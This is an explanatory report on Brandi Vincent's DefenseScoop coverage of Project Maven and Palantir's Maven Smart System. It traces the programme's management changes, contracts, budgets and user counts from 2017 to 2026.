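# Brandi Vincent's coverage of Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

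## Who is Brandi Vincent, and what is the Maven programme she covers?

Brandi Vincent is a senior reporter at DefenseScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US military. Since 2022 she has followed Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures) to military imagery and video. She also covers its best-known offshoot, the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform from the software company Palantir that combines military data on one display and supports planning and targeting. Project Maven started with drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State, and by 2026 the US was using MSS in a war with Iran. Much of what the public knows about the years between comes from journalists, because the programme's budget is secret and reporters cannot get its records through freedom-of-information requests,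 as Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven.

DefenseScoop's biography of Vincent, *Brandi Vincent*, lists a documentary she produced and earlier work at Snapchat, NBC and Nextgov, which covers government technology. She grew up in Louisiana and earned a master's degree in journalism from the University of Maryland. The Defence Media Awards named her Best New Journalist in 2024.

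Vincent began a series on Project Maven on 9 September 2022 with DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management*. The Pentagon was about to divide the programme among three offices: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and location data; the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO); and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security (I&S), where Maven had started. She drew on several conversations with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had helped to found the project, and on statements from press officers at NGA and the CDAO. I&S did not respond by deadline. Much of her later coverage follows the same pattern. It centres on a document or official statement, uses outside sources to interpret it and notes who declined to talk.

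The documents are the strongest part of this evidence. In September 2024, Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration* that two inspectors general had opened an evaluation of the programme, citing their own memorandum. Her article *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) relied on an administrative message that the Marines had posted online the same day, so any reader could check it. For DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she had a four-page memo on the future of MSS from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, dated 9 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) had described the memo on 21 March, almost two weeks before her article. Both newsrooms quoted the same sentence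 from it, which leaves little doubt that the text is genuine.

Some of her sources speak under their own names. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, who said that technical specialists there had made about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war. Samuelson had first-hand knowledge, but also an interest in the result, because his own team made the apps. Vincent also cites outside experts, such as Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who urges wariness about Palantir's ties to the Trump administration. Vincent reports this as Burger's opinion.

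Other sources are anonymous. A former senior defense official makes the bluntest criticism in the April 2026 article on Feinberg's memo. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cites unnamed people who told Vincent that the department had disclosed very little about recent progress in the field. Readers cannot tell how close such people still are to the programme or what they stand to gain. Their complaint about secrecy is easier to believe than most, though, because the Pentagon's replies to Vincent support it.

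Those replies are often refusals on grounds of operational security (OPSEC), the protection of information that could help an adversary. In spring 2026, for *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), DefenseScoop also asked the 11 US combatant commands whether they had received Feinberg's memo and whether the change might disrupt their use of MSS. Each command is responsible for a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or a function, such as transport or cyber operations. Four confirmed that they had received the memo, and two of those said they expected no trouble. Most of the other seven referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

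Vincent states no position on military AI. The only judgment she repeats across her articles in her own voice is that the offices in charge of Maven are "tight-lipped".

### How Project Maven began

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The explainer cites an estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites alone. Shanahan told a conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible" with the money available, as Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported.

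Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed having software review the video first. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Kraus recounts that the demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. On 26 April 2017 Work issued the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first assigned the team to automate part of the work on drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, and told it to fit its algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

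To build computer vision of this kind, people first label the objects in stored images, such as trucks and buildings. Engineers then train a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable settings, by changing those settings until its answers match the labels, after which they can run it on new footage. Detection finds an object and its location in the frame. Classification assigns the object to a category. Tracking links the detections of one object from frame to frame, so that an analyst can follow a truck down a road without watching every second of the footage. Work's memo called first for detection, classification and alerts.

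The team began with 38 classes of object, according to the 2017 Department of Defense news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Shanahan told Vincent that detection, classification and tracking were only the "most basic problem". He said his team went on to finer distinctions, such as the type of a vehicle or building, whether a person was carrying a weapon, and whether that person was an adult or a child. Telling men from women proved harder. In time the software could handle night imagery as well as daytime footage.

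Shanahan singled out the ability to trace events backwards. After a bombing, analysts want to know where the vehicle involved had been over the previous 24 hours. Doing this by eye means rewinding through a day of recordings without losing sight of the vehicle, which "would take an analyst forever", Shanahan told DefenseScoop. Software that can recognise and track vehicles lets the analyst search the recordings instead, and narrow the search to one type of vehicle, such as a white Toyota Hilux. Shanahan granted that this was hard to do across a full 24 hours, but said the team had shown it could be done.

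Shanahan was describing a project he founded, and he told Vincent that he admired Maven more than perhaps anyone else did. Manson's book supports his statement that the first models were in combat operations by the end of the first year, since it describes the team fielding algorithms in Somalia in 2017. Reports differ on how well they worked. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported at the time that military users strongly praised the technology. But according to Kraus's summary of Manson's interviews, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. It also had successes, such as when an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes during a live raid whom all the human screeners had missed. Shanahan's account and Manson's can both be true, because he was looking back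 over five years. But he listed what the software could recognise without giving error rates, and the early rates were high.

Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested against the work in 2018.

### Project Maven, NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

People use "Maven" for three things. Project Maven is the 2017 Pentagon programme. Vincent wrote in 2024 that Project Maven had "matured into Maven" when the Pentagon split it up, and by August 2026 she was calling it "now-defunct". CSIS treats Maven as an ongoing programme that includes the Maven Smart System (MSS) among its many parts. They disagree mostly about terminology, because the name outlasted the original organisation.

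NGA Maven is the part of Project Maven that NGA took over in January 2023, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. GEOINT, short for geospatial intelligence, is intelligence from imagery and location data. NGA Maven's main product is detections, which are objects its models find and identify in images and video. NGA feeds these detections into other military systems. In *National Security Space Programs*, testimony to a House subcommittee by the agency's deputy director, Markham (2026) reported that NGA Maven had over 30,000 active users and more than 40 tools belonging to the armed services and combatant commands.

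MSS is the Palantir platform on which people view such detections alongside much other information. Early users had to view Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video, so from 2018 Cukor worked with several organisations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, on a dedicated display. Kraus writes that Palantir's prototype largely won out and became MSS. MSS and NGA Maven were never clearly separate, because NGA also handled some of the administration of MSS until Feinberg's memo ordered it to hand that work over.

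MSS brings together data that used to sit in separate systems. Vincent lists satellite imagery, sensor readings, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence, and she adds drone video, troop records and supply-chain data in her article on the Marines. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Palantir connects the data through what it calls an Ontology, a software layer that links each dataset to the real things it describes, such as a particular base or piece of equipment. Users see a map on which they can switch kinds of data on and off. Objects detected by the computer-vision models appear inside yellow boxes for a person to check. Users can then plan a response, up to and including a strike, on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026 that MSS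 had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Confusing NGA Maven with MSS leads to wrong user counts. In May 2025, Vincent's DefenseScoop article *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported the NGA director's figure of more than 20,000 active Maven users across more than 35 tools. CSIS puts MSS users at 20,000 that month and uses that number to project roughly 80,000 in 2026. But the director was probably counting NGA Maven's users, because his wording closely matches Markham's later description of that programme. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Vincent's editor-in-chief, Harper (2026), quoted a Pentagon official's separate count for MSS of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

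Anyone who mistakes NGA Maven and MSS for one programme will also think that the Pentagon decided twice to make it a "program of record". A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which makes it much harder to drop. NGA Maven gained that status on 7 November 2023, and Defense Daily covered the change in *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). Feinberg's memo of March 2026 ordered the same status for MSS by the end of September 2026.

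Feinberg justified the order by pointing to a larger plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the US armed services and their allies across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The CDAO describes CJADC2 as a series of connected capabilities, and the Pentagon cannot buy it as a single product. CSIS notes that in April 2025 congressional auditors found the department still had no framework to guide the work. The Pentagon now wants the MSS software at the centre of CJADC2.

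The contract ceiling is also central to Vincent's stories about Palantir's work. It is the most the government may order under a contract, and it can be far more than the government has committed or spent. When the Pentagon raised the ceiling for MSS to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, an Army official told DefenseScoop that the increase was meant to lay the groundwork for future demand, and added, "No acquisition decisions have been made."

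## Who runs Maven, and how did that change?

Two offices now run most of what began as Project Maven. NGA runs NGA Maven, and the CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in November 2026, runs MSS. Until 2022, a single office, I&S, ran the whole programme.

### The split of 2022

The Pentagon's plan to break up Project Maven became public in April 2022. Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program* (2022) covered a speech by Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, who described a narrower transfer than the complete takeover the headline suggested. He said that NGA would gain control of Maven's AI services for geospatial intelligence, along with labelled data, algorithms, and the means to test and evaluate them. In the remarks that Defense One quoted, he did not mention who would get the rest.

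In Vincent's September 2022 DefenseScoop article, press officers said that GEOINT work would move to NGA by the start of fiscal 2023, on 1 October 2022. The CDAO, then a few months old, would keep developing everything else until other organisations were ready to take it, and would finish the handover by fiscal 2025. I&S would oversee the work after the transition, though officials were still deciding how.

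The press officers did not name the organisations that would eventually take over the CDAO's share, and would not tell Vincent who would be responsible for AI governance or for expanding the programme. That August, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had told Vincent that the CDAO had brought in people from the Maven community to work on an "integration layer" of software. This suggests that Hicks wanted the office to connect military systems more than to improve image recognition.

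Shanahan told Vincent that the handover might be the most important transition of the next couple of years. He had worked at I&S and then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon folded into the CDAO in February 2022. He thought Maven had gone almost as far as it could by itself. US forces were using it in Europe, but it was still one AI programme in a very large department, and the handover would show whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could spread a working AI project quickly. If they failed, he said, people might remember Maven as "another fantastic individual siloed project", and the rest of the government would have reason to worry about its own AI plans.

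Shanahan also had a practical reason, since he expected the best new uses to come from troops rather than the Pentagon. An organisation that kept the software to itself would miss those ideas. He wanted units to experiment with Maven in exercises and in training before they deployed. He became more hopeful during his conversations with Vincent, partly because he had heard that NGA's new director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, had made Maven his priority.

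### Why the handover was late

The transfer did not happen on 1 October, and Vincent explained why in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon remains mum on Project Maven as transition is held up* (2022). Congress had not agreed on a defence spending bill for the new fiscal year, so President Biden had signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funded the government until 16 December. Under such a law, the Pentagon has to keep its spending at the previous year's level and generally cannot start new modernisation efforts. Sharp had described NGA's takeover as part of the Pentagon's latest budget request. Until Congress acted on that request, NGA could prepare for Maven but could not formally take it over.

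An NGA spokesperson told Vincent that the agency still planned to make the change early in the fiscal year. Later that month, Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's second-in-command, told her at a convention in Washington that only the stopgap funding was preventing the formal transition (*DOD components slated to take over Project Maven are engaging ‘frequently’*, DefenseScoop, 2022). Palmieri said the engineering teams were already working. An executive board for Maven was due to meet that week, with members from the CDAO, NGA, I&S and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

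Palmieri had an interest in blaming someone else for the delay, but there is little reason to doubt the explanation. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023) also attributed the delay to the drawn-out budget process. More strikingly, none of the officials quoted in Vincent's three articles that autumn mentioned MSS by name, although it later became the most widely known part of Maven. Palmieri said only that the programme had "some other capabilities" that she could not discuss.

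### NGA takes over

NGA took operational control in January 2023, about three months late. C4ISRNET reported that some of the work outside GEOINT had moved to the CDAO by that May, which matched what the press officers had told Vincent. Whitworth said Maven's technology had improved significantly under NGA and that Maven had already contributed to some of the country's most important operations. The agency claimed progress in locating objects accurately, detecting targets and automating work, but Whitworth declined to tell reporters how the military was using the software.

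Mark Munsell, NGA's director of data and innovation, said the war in Ukraine led the agency to train its models to recognise destroyed equipment, which it had not usually done. A model trained only on intact tanks may mistake a burnt-out one for a threat.

Defense Daily reported that NGA Maven became a formal programme, known as a program of record, in November 2023, after what the agency called nine months of intensive work on requirements, documents and approvals. That work must have begun almost as soon as NGA took control. The agency chose the Software Acquisition Pathway, a purchasing route the Pentagon designed to let programmes release software in frequent updates instead of delivering one finished product years later.

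The new status did not cover MSS, although MSS was closely linked to NGA's programme. According to a 2024 Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quoted, NGA's programme supplied the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the CDAO's work on CJADC2, so the CDAO's plans relied partly on systems that another agency ran.

Vincent noticed in October 2022 that the Pentagon's inspector general had listed an evaluation of the handover among its projects for fiscal 2023. The evaluation was to run from 1 March to 31 December 2023 and determine whether NGA had the internal controls it needed to meet the department's goals for the transition.

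On 9 September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced a broader, joint evaluation of how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its GEOINT operations and delivered the technology to the rest of the department, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). This second evaluation could reveal much more about NGA's performance, because an agency can have sound controls and still deliver software that few people find useful. The notice does not mention the 2023 plan or explain whether the joint evaluation replaced it. When DefenseScoop covered the decision to move MSS away from NGA in 2026, it cited no findings from either review, so its coverage does not show whether the auditors' work influenced that decision.

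### Feinberg's memo

On 9 March 2026, Feinberg signed the memo that moved MSS. Reuters was the first to report on it, on 20 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). DefenseScoop later described the memo's management provisions in detail.

Feinberg gave officials almost two dozen tasks to complete by the end of September. He told them to move the administration, oversight and support of MSS from NGA to a program office inside the CDAO. Tom's Hardware reported that he allowed 30 days to transfer oversight. He also put the Army in charge of the contracts.

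Responsibility for security approval also moved. Every military computer system needs an authorising official, who decides whether it is safe enough to operate and accepts the remaining risk. NGA had filled that role for MSS and the commercial cloud it runs on. Feinberg gave the role to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (R&E). His office had placed the CDAO under R&E on 14 August 2025 (CDAO, 2025), so the same part of the Pentagon now both manages MSS and approves its security.

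In 2022, officials expected the CDAO to give up its share of Maven by fiscal 2025. Feinberg instead gave the office more to run. The earlier plan may never have applied to MSS, since officials did not tell Vincent which projects the CDAO would transfer.

The CDAO may not keep MSS, however. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who heads R&E, to prepare a plan to speed up CJADC2. Michael was to consider whether the department needed a single manager for the whole effort, and whether MSS should move permanently into a new CJADC2 office. The CDAO would lead MSS until Feinberg approved the plan.

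A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that they favoured these proposals. They argued that a single manager would force the department to set priorities and would establish accountability that "seems to have been missing". But they also warned that the Pentagon would be tied to Palantir for a decade if the company made MSS the one platform on which all the others depended.

Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that the department did not strictly need the status, but did need to signal to the armed services that they should start taking care of training and maintenance. The Pentagon's standard checklist for supporting a new capability covers areas such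 as doctrine, training, personnel and facilities. According to Probasco, the services do not really start on it until they see a program of record. She blamed the lack of that status for the absence of formal training on MSS and for a shortage of computing power.

But Probasco also thought MSS had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure". She did not believe it would have spread as it did if it had become a program of record earlier, and she worried that the new status would "squash the innovation" that made people like the software.

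There is some evidence against that worry. NGA Maven kept gaining users well after it became a program of record, and the number of MSS users doubled between January and September 2026, while officials were supposed to be carrying out Feinberg's tasks. But neither trend settles the matter. NGA Maven mostly supplies detections to other systems, so it depends less on users inventing new ways to work with it. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior R&E official, linked the growth of MSS to the war with Iran. User counts also don't measure units' freedom to adapt the software, which Probasco wanted to protect.

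She also doubted the schedule, telling DefenseScoop that it felt "aggressive" for a programme that had grown so much so fast. NGA had spent nine months preparing a smaller programme for the same status, and Feinberg allowed less than seven for MSS, in wartime. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush would leave security flaws, but named none. Feinberg left some room for delay by letting R&E adjust the timetable if a task threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to troops.

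Manson, whose book had just come out, told DefenseScoop that, going by the memo's wording, "nothing would change" for NGA Maven, but she planned to check. The instructions that DefenseScoop quoted support her reading, because they deal with MSS and leave NGA its models and detections. It is less clear who will build new models for MSS. Harper reported that Stanley, the CDAO's head, said in September 2026, "We’re developing those algorithms, we’re pushing them out". He may have been speaking for the whole department, including NGA. If he meant his own office, the CDAO and NGA are now doing some of the same work.

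### A new director and an unconfirmed deadline

On 5 August 2026 Vincent reported that the Pentagon had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury as program director for MSS. Solsbury had commanded a military intelligence brigade and served in several special operations units. Before joining the CDAO she had also led technology and data projects for the Army and the joint force.

CDAO's *Leadership*, a web page from before the office changed its name, described her job as working with the armed services to expand and integrate MSS. Her biography there mentioned support for experimentation, close to what Shanahan had hoped for in 2022, but not the testing and accountability that Feinberg had promised.

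The same page shows that several people around MSS had previously worked on it or for Palantir, its maker. Stanley was chief of Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, just before it left I&S, and later worked at Amazon Web Services. Two of his deputies, Davey Gibian and Rob Malpass, are former Palantir employees. Neither man's biography mentions a role in Maven, but their careers are relevant to the concern outside critics raised with Vincent about Palantir's ties to the administration.

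Less than two months before Feinberg's deadline, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control. Earlier in the year, leaders had suggested an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office. It would combine MSS with the CDAO's Edge Data Mesh, a project for sharing data among forces in the field, into a new platform with its own program-of-record status. Anonymous sources told Vincent that Solsbury was directing work related to this idea. The Pentagon might therefore have been planning to absorb MSS into a larger programme while officials worked to make it a separate one.

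It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 30 September deadline. Eight days before it, Harper still described program-of-record status as something Feinberg had directed officials to achieve. On 8 October, Prior (2026) wrote in *Palantir Technologies*, an article for investors, that the department had designated MSS as a program of record. He gave no date and cited no document, and he may have meant the March memo. Others had already talked about the memo as if it settled the matter. In the spring, Burger, the watchdog analyst, told DefenseScoop that MSS was "now" as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be. In late November, Vincent still wrote of a directive to turn MSS into a program of record and did not report that the department had done so. An official announcement, or a separate line for MSS in an enacted defence budget, would be much better evidence than Prior's article.

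### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order in September requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official documents, websites and job titles. In its announcement, the Pentagon listed MSS among the programmes the SIO supports and promised that existing work would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

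The new name does not mean the office has a new kind of technology. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. She added that the order did not change existing AI regulations.

The leadership page on the office's old website named Solsbury and several other senior officials. By 24 November, the page on the redesigned site listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the director of MSS and that several other senior jobs were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm Solsbury's role or identify the current director.

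Vincent had only one source for Solsbury's departure. Solsbury's absence from the redesigned website does not corroborate it, because the redesign removed almost everybody else as well. Savan Kong, who was the Pentagon's first chief experience officer and now runs an AI start-up, told her that reorganisations were normal, but that "who runs a program like Maven isn’t a minor detail." If the source is right, Solsbury left the post less than four months after Vincent reported the appointment.

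## How far has the Maven Smart System spread, and what do the contract figures mean?

In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract, worth up to $480 million, that took MSS from prototype to regular use. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that only a limited number of operators had used the system until then. The contract would open it to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation) and on the Joint Staff. The Pentagon had already used MSS in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, exercises in which the CDAO tests ways to share data across the forces, and expected to keep doing so.

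Palantir was the only bidder for the contract, which the Army awarded as a follow-on to successful prototypes, according to HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. The $480 million was only a ceiling, and the Army would decide the funding for each order separately.

### The 2025 increase

On 21 May 2025 the Pentagon announced that it had raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, and left the end date at 28 May 2029. *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) described the change as an increase in spending. But an Army official told Vincent that there had been no acquisition decisions. That account suggests something closer to a higher credit limit. The Army wanted the paperwork in place so that it could get licences faster if it needed them.

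The contract record supports what the official said. By September 2025 the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, $292.7 million, 23 per cent of the new ceiling. HigherGov also lists $328.9 million as obligated, but that appears to be the full value of the orders placed, including $36.2 million still to come. The total is probably higher now, since the record predates the Iran war.

The Pentagon did have a practical reason to raise the limit. Voidly's copy of a federal spending record shows that the first order under the contract ran until the end of May 2026 and accounted for the whole $292.7 million. The Pentagon had therefore used 61 per cent of the original ceiling on roughly the first two of five years. At that rate, the full five years would cost more than $700 million, even if nobody else started using MSS.

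Officials gave Vincent two explanations for the increase. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the combatant commands were already using MSS more to direct operations, and that the CDAO and the Army had added capacity for them and other parts of the department. The Army official instead said the Army was preparing for future demand "to support Army readiness". Both could be right, since one contract can serve the commands and the Army.

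Vincent could not find out who would get the new licences. The Pentagon referred her to the Army. When she asked which units or commands would come first, an Army official referred her back to the Pentagon. Defense officials added nothing when she tried again, and Palantir declined to comment.

The $1.275 billion ceiling also leaves out some MSS purchases. In September 2024 the Army Research Laboratory awarded Palantir a separate five-year contract, worth up to $99.8 million, to open MSS to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, as Intelligence Community News reported in *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon had obligated $70.7 million on an order for MSS licences, according to Voidly's copy of the order record. The order appears to belong to the $99.8 million contract, in which case the Pentagon had committed most of the contract's five-year maximum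 in one year.

### Counting the users

The user counts in DefenseScoop's coverage do not form a single series. In May 2025, Whitworth gave a figure of more than 20,000 users, probably for NGA Maven, and said it had more than doubled since January. Mazol, the R&E official Harper quoted, put the number of MSS users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September.

The safer reading of the three figures is that NGA Maven's user count grew by about half in a year or so, to the 30,000 that Markham reported, while MSS's doubled in eight months. Treating the figures as a single series leads to the less reliable conclusion that the number of users grew fivefold in 16 months.

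Mazol did not say whether the people "using Maven" included everyone with an account or only those who log in regularly. The difference matters more as the services buy licences that entitle whole organisations to accounts. Palantir told CSIS that the number of MSS users had doubled every six months for more than two years. Mazol's figures suggest slightly slower growth, even though they cover the start of a war.

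MSS has also reached many more organisations. Defense One reported in September 2026 that all US combatant commands were using it. Their use varied widely. Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that MSS was one of several tools it relied on, while Northern Command was looking forward to expanding its use. A month earlier, a Pentagon official had not answered when DefenseScoop asked whether every command could get the latest MSS technology.

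Mazol said the Pentagon was also supplying the National Guard Bureau. Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime, included MSS in its modernisation plans in November. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

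The Pentagon is also finding new uses for the software. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a conference in September that the Pentagon was adding supply-chain, force-readiness and budget data to a system that began as a link between intelligence and operations. He said the Iran war had shown that planners needed a 90-day view of their munitions stocks.

A shortage of secure computing power could slow this down. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. He wants Congress to pay for government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

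### The Marine Corps

The Marine Corps' account of its purchase shows how MSS spreads inside one service. *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) reports that officials completed a deal with Palantir on 15 August 2025 for an enterprise licence, which covers an organisation instead of a fixed number of people. Officials said that the licence gave "all Marines" access and that they had signed it within five months of a request from the field.

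The instructions to units, published the next day, were more restrictive. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) offered unlimited access on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, but only to people who already had accounts there and belonged to a listed organisation. The long list included headquarters, combat divisions, training commands and bases. But it left the Marine Forces Reserve for later, and most of the headquarters that work directly for combatant commands were to get MSS through those commands.

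The five months seem to run from March 2025, when headquarters approved a service-wide purchase. But I Marine Expeditionary Force, a large combat formation based in California, had already asked for an AI-enabled battle management platform in an urgent request that appears to date from 11 September 2024. Counting from that request, the Marines waited about 11 months.

Marines with MSS accounts did not necessarily know how to use the system well. To get an account, they had to register with NGA, request access through an NGA-hosted portal and wait for a manual review. They could then watch short videos or arrange training with their units, NGA or Palantir. Officials expected heavy demand for training and planned to ration it centrally. They also described MSS as a joint program of record six months before Feinberg ordered that it become one, probably because they confused it with NGA Maven,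 which already was one.

Vincent covered the next expansion in October 2026. A new administrative message, effective 1 October, entitled people at every level of the listed organisations to MSS accounts on any network they were authorised to use. An anonymous source familiar with the work told Vincent that this would give the Marines "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top secret versions, and with it an unprecedented ability to share information on the battlefield.

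The 2025 instructions had already covered every echelon, though, so the main changes were the extra networks and the addition of the Reserve. Officials' wording supports the source's claim about the networks, but access is not quite unfettered because Marines still need permission to use each one. The prediction about the battlefield is harder to assess because it depends on whether units connect their data and train their people, and the Marines had yet to publish an updated plan for doing so.

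The coverage gives no price for either expansion. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps releases new guidance on Maven Smart System rollout* (2025), by Harper, noted that the Marines had not disclosed the value of the first deal. In 2026, Vincent asked about the cost of the second and got no immediate answer. The Marines may have used the Army Research Laboratory's $99.8 million contract for the first deal, since the lab was a partner in it.

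### A larger contract and a larger budget

In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg ordered officials to move all MSS contracts to the Army's existing "Enterprise Agreement". This is almost certainly the Palantir deal that the Army announced on 31 July 2025, which merged 75 contracts and subcontracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). The $10 billion is also a ceiling, and adding it to the $1.275 billion for MSS risks counting the same orders twice.

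The Pentagon's budget plans suggest why it needed room to spend more. It asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, as DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported. That one-year request is larger than the total the 2024 contract allowed over five years.

The request was part of a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which pays for licences, engineers, cloud computing and applications from other companies. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on that line in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026, then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. It expects to request at least $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031. CSIS gives a different total for 2027, $2.3 billion, because it combines MSS with the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

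Officials attributed the increase to the system's move from "rapidly deployed product to program of record". Some of it may also come from a change in who pays. The Marines arranged their own licence in 2025, and the Pentagon now wants central funding to widen the services' access, so the budget line could grow faster than total spending on MSS. Nobody outside the department can work out by how much without the prices of the services' own licences.

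Congress had not approved the request when the fiscal year began. President Trump signed a stopgap law in early September that keeps most programmes at their fiscal 2026 funding levels until 11 December, unless Congress passes a full-year bill sooner, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. For Mission Command Applications, the fiscal 2026 level is roughly an eighth of what the Pentagon requested. The law also restricts new programmes, as did the stopgap law that delayed NGA's takeover of Maven in 2022. It bars the Pentagon from signing multiyear contracts without specific permission, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its provisions. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* predicted in late summer that a full-year budget was unlikely before December.

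### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027, and to look for more money through 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that Feinberg did not name the products or say which budgets would pay for them.

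There is no good reason to count this as MSS money. Feinberg praised Palantir for helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions, and Palantir sells software other than MSS for manufacturing. Stanley wants to bring supply chains into MSS, so there may be some overlap, but Vincent found no evidence that the memo would pay for it.

Critics focused on the lack of competition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*, and Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, both pointed out that Feinberg cited none of the legal grounds for buying without competition. The purchases could still be legal, because officials could provide a justification later or place orders under an existing contract. The 2024 MSS contract was also awarded without competition, but its record lists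 the earlier prototypes as the reason.

Two sources told Vincent that the memo grew out of Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a programme begun in February 2026 that brings selected business executives into military procurement. A Pentagon official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department issued similar ones for many companies. The official would not name another company whose memo BOND had influenced, which weakens the claim.

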